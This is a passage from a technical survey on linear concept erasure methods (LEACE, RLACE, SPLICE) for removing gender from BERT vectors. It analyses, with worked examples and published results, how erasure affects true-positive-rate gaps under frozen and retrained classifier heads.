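Now keep the same two coordinates and equally large groups, but return to base rates of 80% for men and 20% for women. Gender has become useful for predicting the class. Before looking at t, the odds that a man belongs are 4 to 1, and the odds that a woman belongs are 1 to 4. Combining these odds with the task signal gives

log-odds of belonging = 2t + g × ln 4

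The most accurate classifier selects a man when t is above −0.69 and a woman when t is above 0.69. It selects 95.5% of the men in the class but only 62.1% of the women.

A developer might try to fix this with LEACE, the linear eraser that equalises group means with the smallest possible edit. The average of t is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women, because more of the men belong to the class. LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero and replaces the first with

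u = t − 0.6g

Both groups now have a mean of zero, so the representation is linearly guarded. The most accurate head selects everyone with u above zero. Among people in the class, u averages 0.4 for men and 1.6 for women. The head therefore selects 65.5% of these men and 94.5% of these women, so the gap in true positive rates has reversed.

| Input to the head | Best gender probe | Men recognised | Women recognised | TPR gap | Task accuracy |
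|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t and g | 100% | 0.955 | 0.621 | −0.33 | 89% |
| t only | 70% | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0 | 84% |
| u = t − 0.6g | 57% | 0.655 | 0.945 | +0.29 | 71% |

A probe that guesses would score 50%, and only a nonlinear probe reaches 57% in the last row. Leakage falls with each row, but the gap in true positive rates disappears and then returns in the other direction, almost as large as before. The classifier in the middle row is fair, even though a probe can still predict gender reasonably well there, because t reveals the class and most people in the class are men. LEACE removes this indirect signal too. The head that uses u comes close to demographic parity, selecting 54% of men and 46% of women, but it does so by favoring women over men of the same class.

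He and colleagues prove that such a shift is unavoidable for linear heads. Suppose that in both groups, a linear score is on average d higher for people in the class than for everyone else, and that the groups' base rates differ by β. If the representation is linearly guarded, then among people of the same class, the group with the higher base rate must score βd lower on average. In the example, β is 0.6 and d is 2, so the scores of men and women in the class differ by 1.2 on average.

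The same reversal occurred in the chest X-ray data of He and colleagues, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They measured how often a linear classifier scored an image with a collapsed lung above one with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. On the original vectors, it did so 95% of the time if the patient with the collapsed lung had a tube and 89% if not. After LEACE, the figures were 61% and 81%, so a collapsed lung became harder to detect in patients who had already received treatment than in those who had not.

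Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the group means within each class instead of overall. On the X-rays, it brought the two figures to 89% and 85%. In the example with t and g, it would leave only the information in t and produce the fair classifier in the middle row. However, a linear probe can again predict the attribute from the class, and fitting the eraser requires knowing the task and having labels for it. Equal means within a class also do not guarantee equal true positive rates, which depend on how many people score above the threshold.

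LEACE mostly harmed linear classifiers. The AUC for ranking images of collapsed lungs above other images (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.907 to 0.731 for a linear classifier, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 for a neural network. The harm also depended on a strong association between task and attribute. Losses were much smaller on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly related, and TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only for the most strongly related pairs.

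### One representation for every task

TC-LEACE can only be used when the task is known, but erasure is appealing partly because one edited set of vectors could serve many tasks. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a representation can guarantee fairness in all of them. The answer depends partly on whether the user is malicious and looks for the head that discriminates most, or is driven by accuracy and takes the most accurate head, ignoring fairness.

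Even demographic parity does not hold under every change of population. For any classifier that selects some people and rejects others, there is a possible population made up only of people it selects from one group and people it rejects from the other. Real populations rarely change so drastically, but a smaller change can also break parity. If the developer applies the head that uses u to a population in which half of each group belongs to the class, the head selects 36% of men and 64% of women, because LEACE subtracted a difference in averages that no longer exists.

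For true positive rates, the problem arises even if the population stays the same. In a single task, a representation can protect against a malicious user and still allow perfect accuracy. The earlier encoder, which gave everyone in an occupation the same vector, would do both. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can do both for two different tasks unless women and men have equal base rates in each task. Their fairness criterion is separation, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates.

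The earlier invented example has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and 200 female and 800 male surgeons. If a representation allows a perfect surgeon classifier, a malicious user can present that classifier as a detector of medical staff. It would recognise 200 of the 1,100 women (18%) but 800 of the 900 men (89%).

The theorem sets a demanding standard by requiring perfect accuracy in both tasks and fairness from every possible head. A developer who trained a medical-staff classifier for accuracy would not end up with a surgeon detector. The result rules out a guarantee of fairness for all future uses, but the classifier may still be fair in any one use.

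For an accuracy-driven user, removing a feature can narrow or widen the gap. Lechner and colleagues prove that for a broad class of features, there is a population in which deleting the feature makes the most accurate classifier fairer alongside one set of other features and less fair alongside another. Both effects can occur in the 80/20 population. Deleting g from the pair (t, g) closes the gap of 0.33. The pair (t − g, g) contains the same information, so the most accurate classifier starts with the same gap. But deleting g from this pair leaves t − g, from which the most accurate head recognises 50% of the men and 98% of the women, a gap of 0.48 in the other direction.

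Deletion never helps a malicious user and may hinder one, because it reduces the number of possible heads. Low leakage is therefore more reassuring about what someone could do with a representation than about what an ordinary developer will do with it.

### Erasure when the population changes

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when hiding an attribute can improve accuracy for each group rather than just make the groups more equal. They call a fair representation effective if it removes attribute information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label in the test data.

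If the training and test data have the same distribution, erasure cannot both remove attribute information and be harmless. Ordinary training keeps this information only if it helps to predict the label, so erasure has something to remove only if the attribute is useful in the training data. The attribute is then also useful in the test data, so removing it does harm. In the 80/20 population, for example, gender helps to predict the label, and LEACE reduced accuracy from 89% to 71%.

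The proof assumes that ordinary training discards whatever does not help with the task. This is plausible for a large network trained thoroughly on that task, but BERT learned from general text and keeps information about gender whether or not a later task needs it. Networks trained on a specific task may also keep information that the task does not need. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder on balanced sentiment data without an adversary, and a probe still predicted race from it with 64.5% accuracy, although dialect may have helped the encoder interpret sentiment.

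Jones and colleagues also assume that a representation without attribute information cannot use features that reveal the attribute. This assumption is too strong, because an encoder can use gender to remove its effect from those features. Suppose half of each group belongs to the class, but t is one unit higher for every man and one unit lower for every woman than in the balanced example. Then t − g contains no information about gender but keeps all the information that helps predict the class, even if the test data match the training data.

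Such a correction cannot keep all the useful information when base rates differ and the input reveals gender. A representation that kept all of it would give each person the same probability of belonging to the class as the full input does. Those probabilities average 80% for men and 20% for women, so the representation would still reveal gender.

Jones and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training that hides the attribute, using five medical image datasets and eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data had the same distribution, hiding the attribute left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination.

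They then introduced a bias into the training data for one group and tested on unaltered data. They blurred half of that group's images that showed disease, removed half of them, or labelled half of them as healthy. Hiding the attribute improved accuracy only with the blurred images, and only where the attribute was easy to predict from the images. Where it was hard to predict, hiding it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. They found the same pattern with a method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) that hides the attribute within each class.

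These findings are only partly encouraging for occupation prediction. Gender is very easy to predict from biographies, which favours erasure. But occupations differ greatly in their shares of women, and hiding the attribute brought little benefit for two of the changes, including the one that altered base rates, removing images. The experiments also measured accuracy for each group, not true positive rates, and they retrained whole networks instead of editing finished vectors.

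Accuracy and the TPR gap can respond differently to a change of population. Suppose the developer trains both heads in the 80/20 population and uses them where half of each group belongs to the class. Without erasure, accuracy falls from 89% to 79%, because the head still favours men. With LEACE, it rises from 71% to 80%, so erasure now gives slightly higher accuracy. But the head that uses u still correctly classifies 65.5% of the men and 94.5% of the women in the class, since a change in base rates alone does not affect true positive rates. A head that used only t would have no gap and an accuracy of 84%.

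A developer would need unbiased test data to find out whether erasure helps in this way. As Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had such data could train on them and would not need to hide the attribute.

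## When a linear probe fails but a classifier's outputs still reveal the attribute

If women's and men's representations have exactly the same distribution, no head's predictions can reveal gender. Linear erasers guarantee only that a linear probe will fail to recover it. Because the task head is usually linear too, several earlier papers assumed that it could not recover gender either. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that this assumption holds for yes-or-no tasks under certain conditions, but can fail badly when the head chooses among several occupations.

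### Information that a limited probe can use

They measure leakage with V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. V stands for a family of probes, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average log loss that a constant guess can achieve on gender Z, and let H_V(Z | X) be the lowest that any probe in V can achieve when it sees the vector X. Then

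I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

V-information is the earlier log-loss measure of leakage, applied to the best probe in the family V instead of the one a researcher happened to train. If V contains every possible probe, V-information equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses the same difference in loss to score how strongly a representation encodes a concept.

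An eraser h ε-guards the vectors against V if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε

When V is the family of log-linear models, which includes logistic regression and its multiclass version, softmax regression, this is called log-linear guardedness. For this family, the V-information is exactly zero if and only if women and men have the same mean vector.

No computation on X can increase its mutual information with Z, a property called the data-processing inequality. V-information lacks this property. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted text, so decryption creates usable information.

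A task head's decisions can reveal gender even when a linear probe on the erased vector cannot. Suppose the vector is a single number x, and there are as many women as men. For 90% of the men x is 1, and for the rest it is −9. For 90% of the women x is −1, and for the rest it is 9. Both groups average zero, so the best logistic probe gives x zero weight and assigns everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But a head that selects everyone with x above zero selects 90% of the men and 10% of the women. A second probe trained only on the head's decisions can predict gender with 90% accuracy, and its V-information is 0.53 bits. Together, the head and the second probe assign a 10% probability of being a woman when x is above zero and 90% when it is below, a step function that logistic regression on x cannot represent.

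Belrose and colleagues prove that every linear classifier satisfies demographic parity after LEACE, but they define parity by the classifier's average score rather than its decisions. In the example, both groups have an average score of zero.

Hiding an attribute from one family of probes may also fail to hide it from another. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network and then attacked them with other types. On three datasets common in fairness research, the type used in training usually extracted the least information about the attribute.

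### Yes-or-no decisions

For heads that make a yes-or-no decision, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell obtain a guarantee by considering a simplified family of probes. A discretised probe is linear, but it can give only two probabilities, δ on one side of its boundary and 1 − δ on the other. Call this family D, and let Ŷ be the decision of a linear head. Their Theorem 3.2 states that

if I_D(h(X) → Z) < ε, then I_D(Ŷ → Z) < ε

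so the decision cannot leak more than the limit set for the vectors.

The proof compares a probe given only the decision with one given the whole vector. The first can either predict the same gender regardless of the decision or predict one gender for "yes" and the other for "no". The head's decision depends only on which side of a flat boundary the vector is on, so a discretised probe of the vector could use the same boundary and give the same answers. Therefore, for every probe of the decision, some probe of the vector does equally well.

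The discretisation matters more than it may seem. When a probe can give only two probabilities, its loss depends only on how often it is right. For δ above one half, the information works out to

I_D = (accuracy of the best linear classifier − share of the larger group) × log₂[δ / (1 − δ)]

The theorem is therefore about accuracy, and equal group means are not enough to satisfy its condition. In the example with the single number x, a linear classifier with its boundary at zero is 90% accurate, even though logistic regression finds nothing. To rely on the theorem, an auditor would have to search for the most accurate boundary, which is much harder to compute than the one with the lowest log loss.

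Proposition 4.4 is the basis of the link between leakage and demographic parity mentioned earlier. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and someone guesses "woman" for everyone the head selects and "man" for everyone it rejects. The accuracy of these guesses is

½ + ½ × (selection rate of women − selection rate of men)

If no linear classifier can guess gender with accuracy above ½ + ε, the head's selection rates for women and men can differ by at most 2ε. The paper adds the differences for "yes" and "no", which gives a bound of 4ε on the total demographic-parity gap. For example, if the best linear classifier is right 52% of the time, the selection rates differ by at most four percentage points.

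The bound covers every linear yes-or-no head, so it applies both to an operator who keeps an old head and to a developer who trains a new one. It holds even if the class consists mostly of men, as long as the whole population is balanced, but it can fail without that balance. Suppose there are 900 men and 100 women, and the representation records only whether the head selects someone. If the head selects 180 men (20%) and 60 women (60%), men still outnumber women among both those selected and those not selected. No probe can then beat the 90% accuracy of guessing "man" for everyone, despite the large gap in selection rates.

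An earlier result avoids this problem. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) score a probe by its accuracy on women plus its accuracy on men, minus one, so that each group counts equally whatever its size. They prove that no yes-or-no head, linear or not, can have a parity gap larger than the best possible score. In the example with 900 men, a probe that guesses "woman" for the people selected would score 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4, which equals the gap in selection rates. But the proof requires a probe that can reproduce any head's decisions, and a weak probe would understate the possible unfairness.

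Neither limit on demographic parity restricts the gap in true positive rates. In the earlier population with base rates of 80% and 20%, the most accurate linear classifier of gender after LEACE is right about 53.5% of the time. Selection rates can therefore differ by at most about seven percentage points, but the gap in true positive rates was 29 points.

To bound that gap, the probe must also be given each person's true class. Madras and colleagues prove that when the adversary is given both the representation and the true label, its best score bounds the differences in both false positive and false negative rates. In the 80/20 population, a probe restricted to people in the class could guess gender with about 73% accuracy, averaged over women and men. From this, the developer would learn that the gap could be up to 45 points, compared with the seven that the overall probe allowed.

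When class and gender are associated, a developer cannot linearly guard vectors both overall and within each class unless the vectors lose their linear signal about the class. This follows from the shift within each class that He and colleagues proved unavoidable. The limit applies even to the eraser that Holstege and colleagues designed to keep the class signal.

### Choosing among several occupations

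With twenty-eight occupations, a head labels a biography "nurse" only if the nurse score is higher than the other twenty-seven. The boundary between any two occupations is flat, but the region labeled "nurse" can have many sides, so there may be no single linear probe that matches it. The argument behind Theorem 3.2 therefore doesn't apply.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell illustrate this with four clusters of people, one in each quadrant of a plane. In a simple version, half of the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of the men are at (−1, 1) and half at (1, −1). Women and men both average (0, 0), so the best logistic probe gives everyone a 50% probability. A softmax head with four labels could have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

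| Position | Gender | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Woman | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | A |
| (−1, 1) | Man | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | B |
| (−1, −1) | Woman | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C |
| (1, −1) | Man | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | D |

Each score has the same average for women as for men, so the scores are linearly guarded, like the vectors. But choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. Everyone with label A or C is a woman and everyone with B or D is a man, so a second linear classifier given only the label recovers gender perfectly.

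Theorem 3.4 generalises the example to what the paper calls Voronoi distributions, in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions and everyone in a region has the same gender. For any such distribution, even a log-linearly guarded one, there is a softmax head whose predicted label reveals gender almost completely, with V-information arbitrarily close to the maximum of one bit.

The proof builds the head with one label per region. Each label's score is a sum of one term per boundary, with signs chosen so that every term is positive inside that label's region. In any other region, at least one term is negative, so that region's own label scores higher. Scaling up the weights pushes the head's probability for the correct label towards 100%.

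The assumption is strict, because real biographies of women and men can be close together. If a region contains biographies of both, its label reveals only which gender is more common there, so the leakage is partial.

The theorem for several labels uses ordinary log loss, while the one for yes-or-no heads uses discretised probes, which set a stricter standard. The four clusters are not guarded by that stricter standard, since a line that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) classifies three of the four correctly. Even a yes-or-no head that selects only that corner would select half of the women and none of the men, so the example does not by itself show that having more labels causes the leakage.

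Suppose every square of a chessboard holds the same number of people, with women on the black squares and men on the white. A linear probe has to split the board with a straight line. A line parallel to a diagonal does about as well as any, but it guesses gender correctly on only 36 of the 64 squares, or 56%. A yes-or-no head can therefore produce only a modest parity gap. But a softmax head with 64 labels can give every square its own label, which reveals gender exactly. On a larger board, a straight line does even worse, while a head with enough labels still reveals gender exactly.

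*Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every function that applies a logistic curve to a linear score has the same average for women and men, then the two groups have identical distributions and every head satisfies demographic parity. This condition is much stronger than zero V-information for logistic regression. The four clusters satisfy the weaker condition but not the stronger one, because a logistic function that is close to one only near (1, 1) averages about one half for women and about zero for men.

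In practice the averages will not match exactly. When the differences are small, Kim and colleagues bound the parity gaps for heads that a small neural network can approximate well. *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) extends this approach to another family of simple functions and shows that protection against that family also covers a much larger class of heads. These bounds apply to averages of smooth functions of a head's output, so a sharp threshold or a choice among many labels can still magnify a small difference.

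Simai and colleagues aim for full independence between the erased vectors and the attribute. Their criterion, perfect nonlinear guardedness, also requires the vectors to keep as much other information about the input as independence allows. They prove that an eraser meets this criterion in the ideal case where the vectors are independent of gender and a decoder can reconstruct the input exactly from the vector and the person's gender. Such vectors would guarantee demographic parity even for a head with many labels.

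### Heads trained on BERT biographies

To find out how much real classifier heads leak gender, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell compressed BERT's vectors for the biographies to 256 dimensions and erased gender with RLACE. Log-linear probes trained on the resulting vectors were at most two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

For yes-or-no decisions, they drew 15 random pairs of occupations, such as physician and nurse or teacher and surgeon, and estimated three quantities on held-out biographies:

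- the V-information about gender in the original vectors, as a reference for what a linear probe could extract before erasure
- the V-information in the predictions of a head trained to tell the two occupations apart
- the V-information in the output of a head trained to reveal as much about gender as possible

The original vectors revealed a lot about gender. The heads trained to reveal gender recovered some of this information, but less, which suggests that RLACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies. The heads trained on occupation leaked much less than either.

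The occupation heads are the ones a developer would train, so their low leakage is encouraging, but it does not show that their true positive rates are equal. The low leakage may also come from mistakes that hide gender differences between occupations. Nurses are more often women than physicians are, so a head that separated the two perfectly would reveal a good deal about gender.

The multiclass experiment used heads with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 labels, which did not stand for occupations. The researchers trained each head together with a second classifier that predicted gender from the head's output. During training, the second classifier received the head's probabilities, because choosing a single label gives no useful gradient. At test time, it received only the chosen label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly from vectors on which an ordinary linear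 probe had nearly failed.

This result shows what an attacker can do, since the only goal of training was to predict gender. Training used 25,000 batches of 2,048 examples, or about 200 passes through the training biographies. Together, the two classifiers are in effect a small neural network with a narrow middle layer, so it is not surprising that they can find nonlinear traces of gender. Belrose and colleagues also point out that a classifier stacked on softmax outputs can recover erased information, but that the combination is no longer linear. *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (2021) had used geometry to reach a related conclusion, that a single projection is generally not enough to block separators more flexible than a straight line.

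In the four-cluster example, training on occupations would produce one of these leaking heads if the four clusters were four occupations. The head would learn the labels A to D because they are correct, and it would reveal gender only because each occupation had members of one gender. If other coordinates determined occupation and the clusters were unrelated to it, using the clusters would not improve accuracy, and the trained head's predictions could be independent of gender even though a different head would reveal it.

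Real occupations probably fall between these extremes. For more than two labels, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell report results only for heads trained to reveal gender, so their experiments do not show how much information about gender an ordinary classifier of twenty-eight occupations would leak. They also do not test an operator's frozen head.

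## The same erased representations under a frozen and a retrained head

A gender probe measures leakage from the erased vectors, so its score is the same whether the classifier head is frozen or retrained, even if the two heads have different true-positive-rate gaps. On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE more than halved the gap with the frozen head, but retraining the head undid most of the improvement.

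### Three ways to score an occupation

A linear head has a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each occupation k. For an original vector x, its score (or logit) for that occupation is

original score = w_k · x + b_k

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

With two genders, the LEACE formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − a(x) d

Here d is the women's mean vector minus the men's, and a(x) is a number that estimates the person's gender from the vector. It is the prediction of a least-squares regression, shifted and rescaled so that its mean is zero overall and exactly 1 higher for women than for men. If the groups are equally large, a(x) averages +0.5 for women and −0.5 for men.

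A frozen head keeps its weights and constant, so its score becomes

frozen score = w_k · x + b_k − a(x) (w_k · d)

The product w_k · d is the difference between women's and men's average scores for the occupation before erasure. Suppose the head scores women 2 points higher than men for "nurse" on average, and 1 point lower for "physician". If a(x) is 0.5 for Nancy Lee, her nurse score falls by 1 and her physician score rises by 0.5, so her nurse score falls by 1.5 points relative to her physician score. For a male nurse with an a(x) of −0.5, the nurse score rises by 1.5 points relative to the physician score. The classifier will correctly classify some male nurses it used to misclassify, and may misclassify some female nurses near the boundary, so the gap for nurses narrows.

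A retrained head has new weights v_k and constants c_k, fitted to the erased vectors and the occupation labels:

retrained score = v_k · x + c_k − a(x) (v_k · d)

Under either head, women and men have the same average score for every occupation. The frozen head keeps its old weights, while the retrained head learns whichever weights fit the labels best. Those labels still correlate with gender, because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. Training therefore rewards the use of any remaining gender information that helps predict the occupation. Without regularisation, the retrained head's training loss cannot be higher than the frozen head's, but nothing in the training limits the gap between women and men.

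### What retraining can still use

Retraining the head after LEACE would change nothing if the head were a least-squares regression that predicted 1 for members of an occupation and 0 for everyone else, provided that the developer fitted the head and the eraser to the same data. LEACE subtracts a(x) d from the vector, and this part is uncorrelated with every coordinate of what remains. In least squares, dropping a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others leaves the best weights on the others unchanged, so the old head would already be the best one for the erased vectors.

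Classifiers for the biographies usually use logistic regression. A biography that the head classifies correctly with high confidence adds almost nothing to the loss, so the fit depends mostly on borderline cases. LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women across all biographies, but a gender difference can remain among the borderline cases if an opposite difference among the clear cases cancels it.

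Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with three coordinates for each person:

- t is the task signal. In each gender it is +1 for 250 people who clearly belong to the class, −1 for 250 who clearly do not, and 0 for 500 borderline people. Of the borderline people, 450 men and 200 women belong.
- g is +1 for men and −1 for women.
- f is a feature of writing style. Among borderline people it is +1 for 90% of the men and 10% of the women, and among the clear cases it is +1 for 10% of the men and 90% of the women. For everyone else it is −1.

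The original head gives t a weight large enough to decide all the clear cases. It decides the borderline cases using g, selecting every man and no woman. It gives f no weight because f adds nothing when g already encodes gender.

Both f and t average zero within each gender, so LEACE only has to set g to zero to make the vectors linearly guarded. The frozen head can then no longer separate borderline men from borderline women, and because its constant slightly favours selection, it selects all of them.

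f has become useful to a developer who retrains the head. Among borderline people, 85% of those with f = +1 belong to the class, compared with 45% of those with f = −1. The retrained head selects the first group, which is mostly men, and rejects the second.

| Head | Vectors | Men recognised | Women recognised | TPR gap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 100% | 55.6% | −0.44 | 87.5% |
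| Frozen | Erased | 100% | 100% | 0 | 82.5% |
| Retrained | Erased | 93.6% | 60.0% | −0.34 | 85.0% |

Retraining brings back half of the lost accuracy and about three quarters of the gap. The frozen head is perfectly fair here only because of how the example is built. In the earlier population with base rates of 80% and 20%, the frozen and retrained heads make identical decisions after LEACE, and both have the reversed gap of 0.29.

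### LEACE on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues took BERT's vectors for the biographies, erased gender with LEACE and predicted the twenty-eight occupations with logistic regression.

| Stage | Occupation accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After erasure and refitting the head | 78.1% | 0.158 | not given |

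Erasure lowered the gap by 0.114, but refitting the head raised it by 0.074, undoing about 65% of the reduction. Refitting also increased the number of biographies classified correctly by about eight per thousand. Both heads used the same erased vectors, so a gender probe would have found the same information in either case.

Squaring the correlations shows that, before the refit, the proportion of the variation in gaps that follows the share of women fell from 75% to 15%. If the average gap is close to zero, the RMS gap can be split roughly into a part that follows the share of women, which fell from about 0.17 to 0.03, and a part that does not, which fell only from about 0.10 to 0.08. Erasure removed most of the tendency to do worse on women in occupations where women are scarce, but it left most of the other differences between women and men. Sampling error in small occupations such as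 rapper probably accounts for some of those.

The paper is not entirely clear about which head produced the gap of 0.084. According to its description of the method, the researchers fitted the occupation classifier to the erased vectors, which would make it a retrained head. But the paper then reports results from "re-fitting" the classifier to the same vectors. If the first head had already been fitted to them, a second fit with the same settings should have given much the same accuracy and gap.

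The more coherent reading is that 77.3% and 0.084 come from the original head, applied unchanged to the erased vectors, and 78.1% and 0.158 from a retrained one. The accuracies fit this reading, since a head fitted to the erased vectors should usually do better on them than one fitted to the originals. The published code does not confirm which reading is right; its documentation, EleutherAI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, describes replication only for the experiments on parts of speech and language models. If both heads were instead retrained with different settings, the figures would not show what happens when an operator keeps an old head, but they would still show two heads with very different gaps on the same erased vectors.

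The experiments with RLACE support the frozen-head reading. Ravfogel and colleagues refitted the occupation head after every erasure. (Their label "BERT-frozen" means they did not train the encoder on occupations, not that they froze the head.) Removing one direction with RLACE lowered the RMS gap by 25%, from 0.145 to 0.109. With LEACE, the gap was 58% below its starting point before refitting and 20% below it afterward. The refitted result is much closer to the RLACE result, which certainly came from retrained heads. The comparison is rough because the two baselines differ, even though the classifiers were almost equally accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that Ravfogel and colleagues first compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions.

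After RLACE removed one direction, the correlation between gap and share of women also fell less than after LEACE with what was probably a frozen head, from 0.813 to 0.680. Splitting the RMS gap in the same way suggests that the part related to the share of women fell by a little over a third, from 0.12 to 0.07, compared with about four fifths after LEACE. The rest stayed at about 0.08. Removing a hundred directions with RLACE instead of one lowered the total gap only slightly further, to 0.102.

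Erasure helped retrained heads even less when the encoder had been trained on the task. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on occupation prediction, erased gender from the resulting vectors with RLACE and refitted the head. The gender probe's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 54.6%, close to the baseline of 53.5%. The RMS gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. Each figure varied by about 0.011 over five runs, so the drop may be noise. Occupation accuracy stayed at 85.1%.

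One explanation is that fine-tuning had already turned cues related to gender into evidence about occupation. The layers below the head could have combined "she" with other words to make a biography look more like a nurse's, and that evidence would remain after one direction was removed. Another is that the fine-tuned head may have hardly used the linear gender direction. Testing a frozen head would partly distinguish these explanations, because erasure changes its scores only by a(x)(w_k · d). If its decisions also stayed the same, the head had made little use of the direction.

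Belrose and colleagues do not report how much their gaps vary across repeated runs. But the difference of 0.074 between their two heads is several times the run-to-run variation Ravfogel and colleagues found, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Routine maintenance could widen the fairness gap again after erasure. Suppose a company erases gender from its vectors, keeps the old head and measures a small gap. A year later it refits the head to improve accuracy, perhaps with newly collected biographies. Much of the original gap could return, but an audit based on a gender probe would find nothing new because the encoder and eraser have not changed.

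### Erasers that cancel the same directions

Holstege and colleagues prove in their second theorem, mentioned earlier, that projections which remove the same directions lead to identical predictions after refitting without regularisation. A projection is a linear edit that has no further effect when applied a second time.

Let P₁ and P₂ be two projections that cancel the same directions, after centring the data. The proof needs only a few steps:

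1. The difference between x and P₂x lies entirely in the cancelled directions.
2. P₁ maps that difference to zero, so P₁x = P₁(P₂x). Anyone who has the output of P₂ can therefore compute the output of P₁, and the reverse holds too.
3. A head with weights w on the first set of vectors gives the score w · P₁x. A head on the second set can give exactly the same score by using the weights P₁ᵀw, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped.
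4. Both developers can therefore choose from the same set of scores. If the loss is the only criterion and has a single best solution, they end up with the same predictions.

For two genders, LEACE and SAL both cancel the direction d between the group means. SAL is an earlier eraser that uses an orthogonal projection and does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. Without regularisation, the refitted head would have had the same gap after either method. The theorem does not cover a comparison between erasing one direction and erasing the hundred that INLP removed, because those erasers cancel different directions.

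The equality fails under regularisation because two heads may need weights of different sizes to give identical scores. It also fails with a frozen head because the operator never converts w into P₁ᵀw.

Holstege and colleagues designed their own eraser, SPLICE, for these two situations. Like LEACE, it makes the vectors' covariance with gender zero. It also leaves their covariance with a chosen task label exactly as it was, and among all the linear edits that do both, it makes the smallest one. With one task label and two genders, its edit has the same form as that of LEACE:

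r(x) = x − a*(x) d

The new estimate a*(x) is still exactly 1 higher for women than for men on average, but it is uncorrelated with the task label. LEACE moves a nurse towards the men's side partly because nursing vocabulary helps predict that someone is a woman. SPLICE has to estimate gender so that nurses do not move on average.

The 80/20 population is an example of how little this may do for fairness. Each person's vector is (t, g), and the original head's score is 2t + 1.39g. Every eraser that cancels the direction between the group means leaves only multiples of u = t − 0.6g.

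| Eraser | Erased vector | Score from the frozen head | Sum of squared weights needed for a score of 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (0.74u, −0.44u) | 0.86u | 5.4 |
| LEACE | (u, 0) | 2u | 4.0 |
| SPLICE | (1.56u, 0.94u) | 4.4u | 1.2 |

SPLICE stretches the remaining signal to keep both covariances with the class at their original values. A penalty on squared weights therefore shrinks a retrained head's scores least after SPLICE and most after SAL. The frozen head's scores also differ, by a factor of five between SAL and SPLICE.

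But all three frozen heads in the table select the people with u above zero, so they produce the same reversed gap as before. SPLICE only makes the frozen head more confident in the same decisions. In this case it makes the head too confident, since a head fitted to u without regularisation would give a score of roughly 1.0u. Preserving the covariance with the class keeps the average link between the vectors and the label, but it does not ensure that the head recognises women and men equally well.

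The choice of eraser can also change a frozen head's decisions. If the operator's head had given g more than about 1.7 times the weight of t, the SAL score would have become a negative multiple of u, and the head would have selected the people it should reject. LEACE and SPLICE would not have reversed the score's sign. With many occupations, an edit can change which score is highest even without reversing any signs, because it can stretch some occupations' scores more than others.

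Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly gender was linked to occupation in the biographies, and measured overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is usually the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and occupation. They found that SPLICE damaged the main task less than earlier linear erasers did. Worst-group accuracy is closely related to the TPR gap, because the accuracy for a group such as female surgeons is the true positive rate for women in that occupation. Its advantage over the TPR gap is that levelling down cannot improve it.

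Worst-group accuracy can also rise while a large gap remains. In the 80/20 population, the head does worst before erasure on women in the class and men outside it, classifying 62.1% of them correctly. After LEACE, it does worst on men in the class and women outside it, classifying 65.5% of them correctly. Worst-group accuracy has therefore improved by more than three points, but the gap is almost as large as before and overall accuracy is much lower.

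Holstege and colleagues also tested frozen Llama language models on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a stereotypically male or female occupation. They estimated separately how much the models' predictions followed stereotypes and how much they followed facts about gender. They again found that SPLICE preserved useful information better than the earlier erasers. Separating the two effects matters with a frozen model because an edit that weakens stereotypes could also make the model worse at using a person's stated gender.

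### Frozen language models

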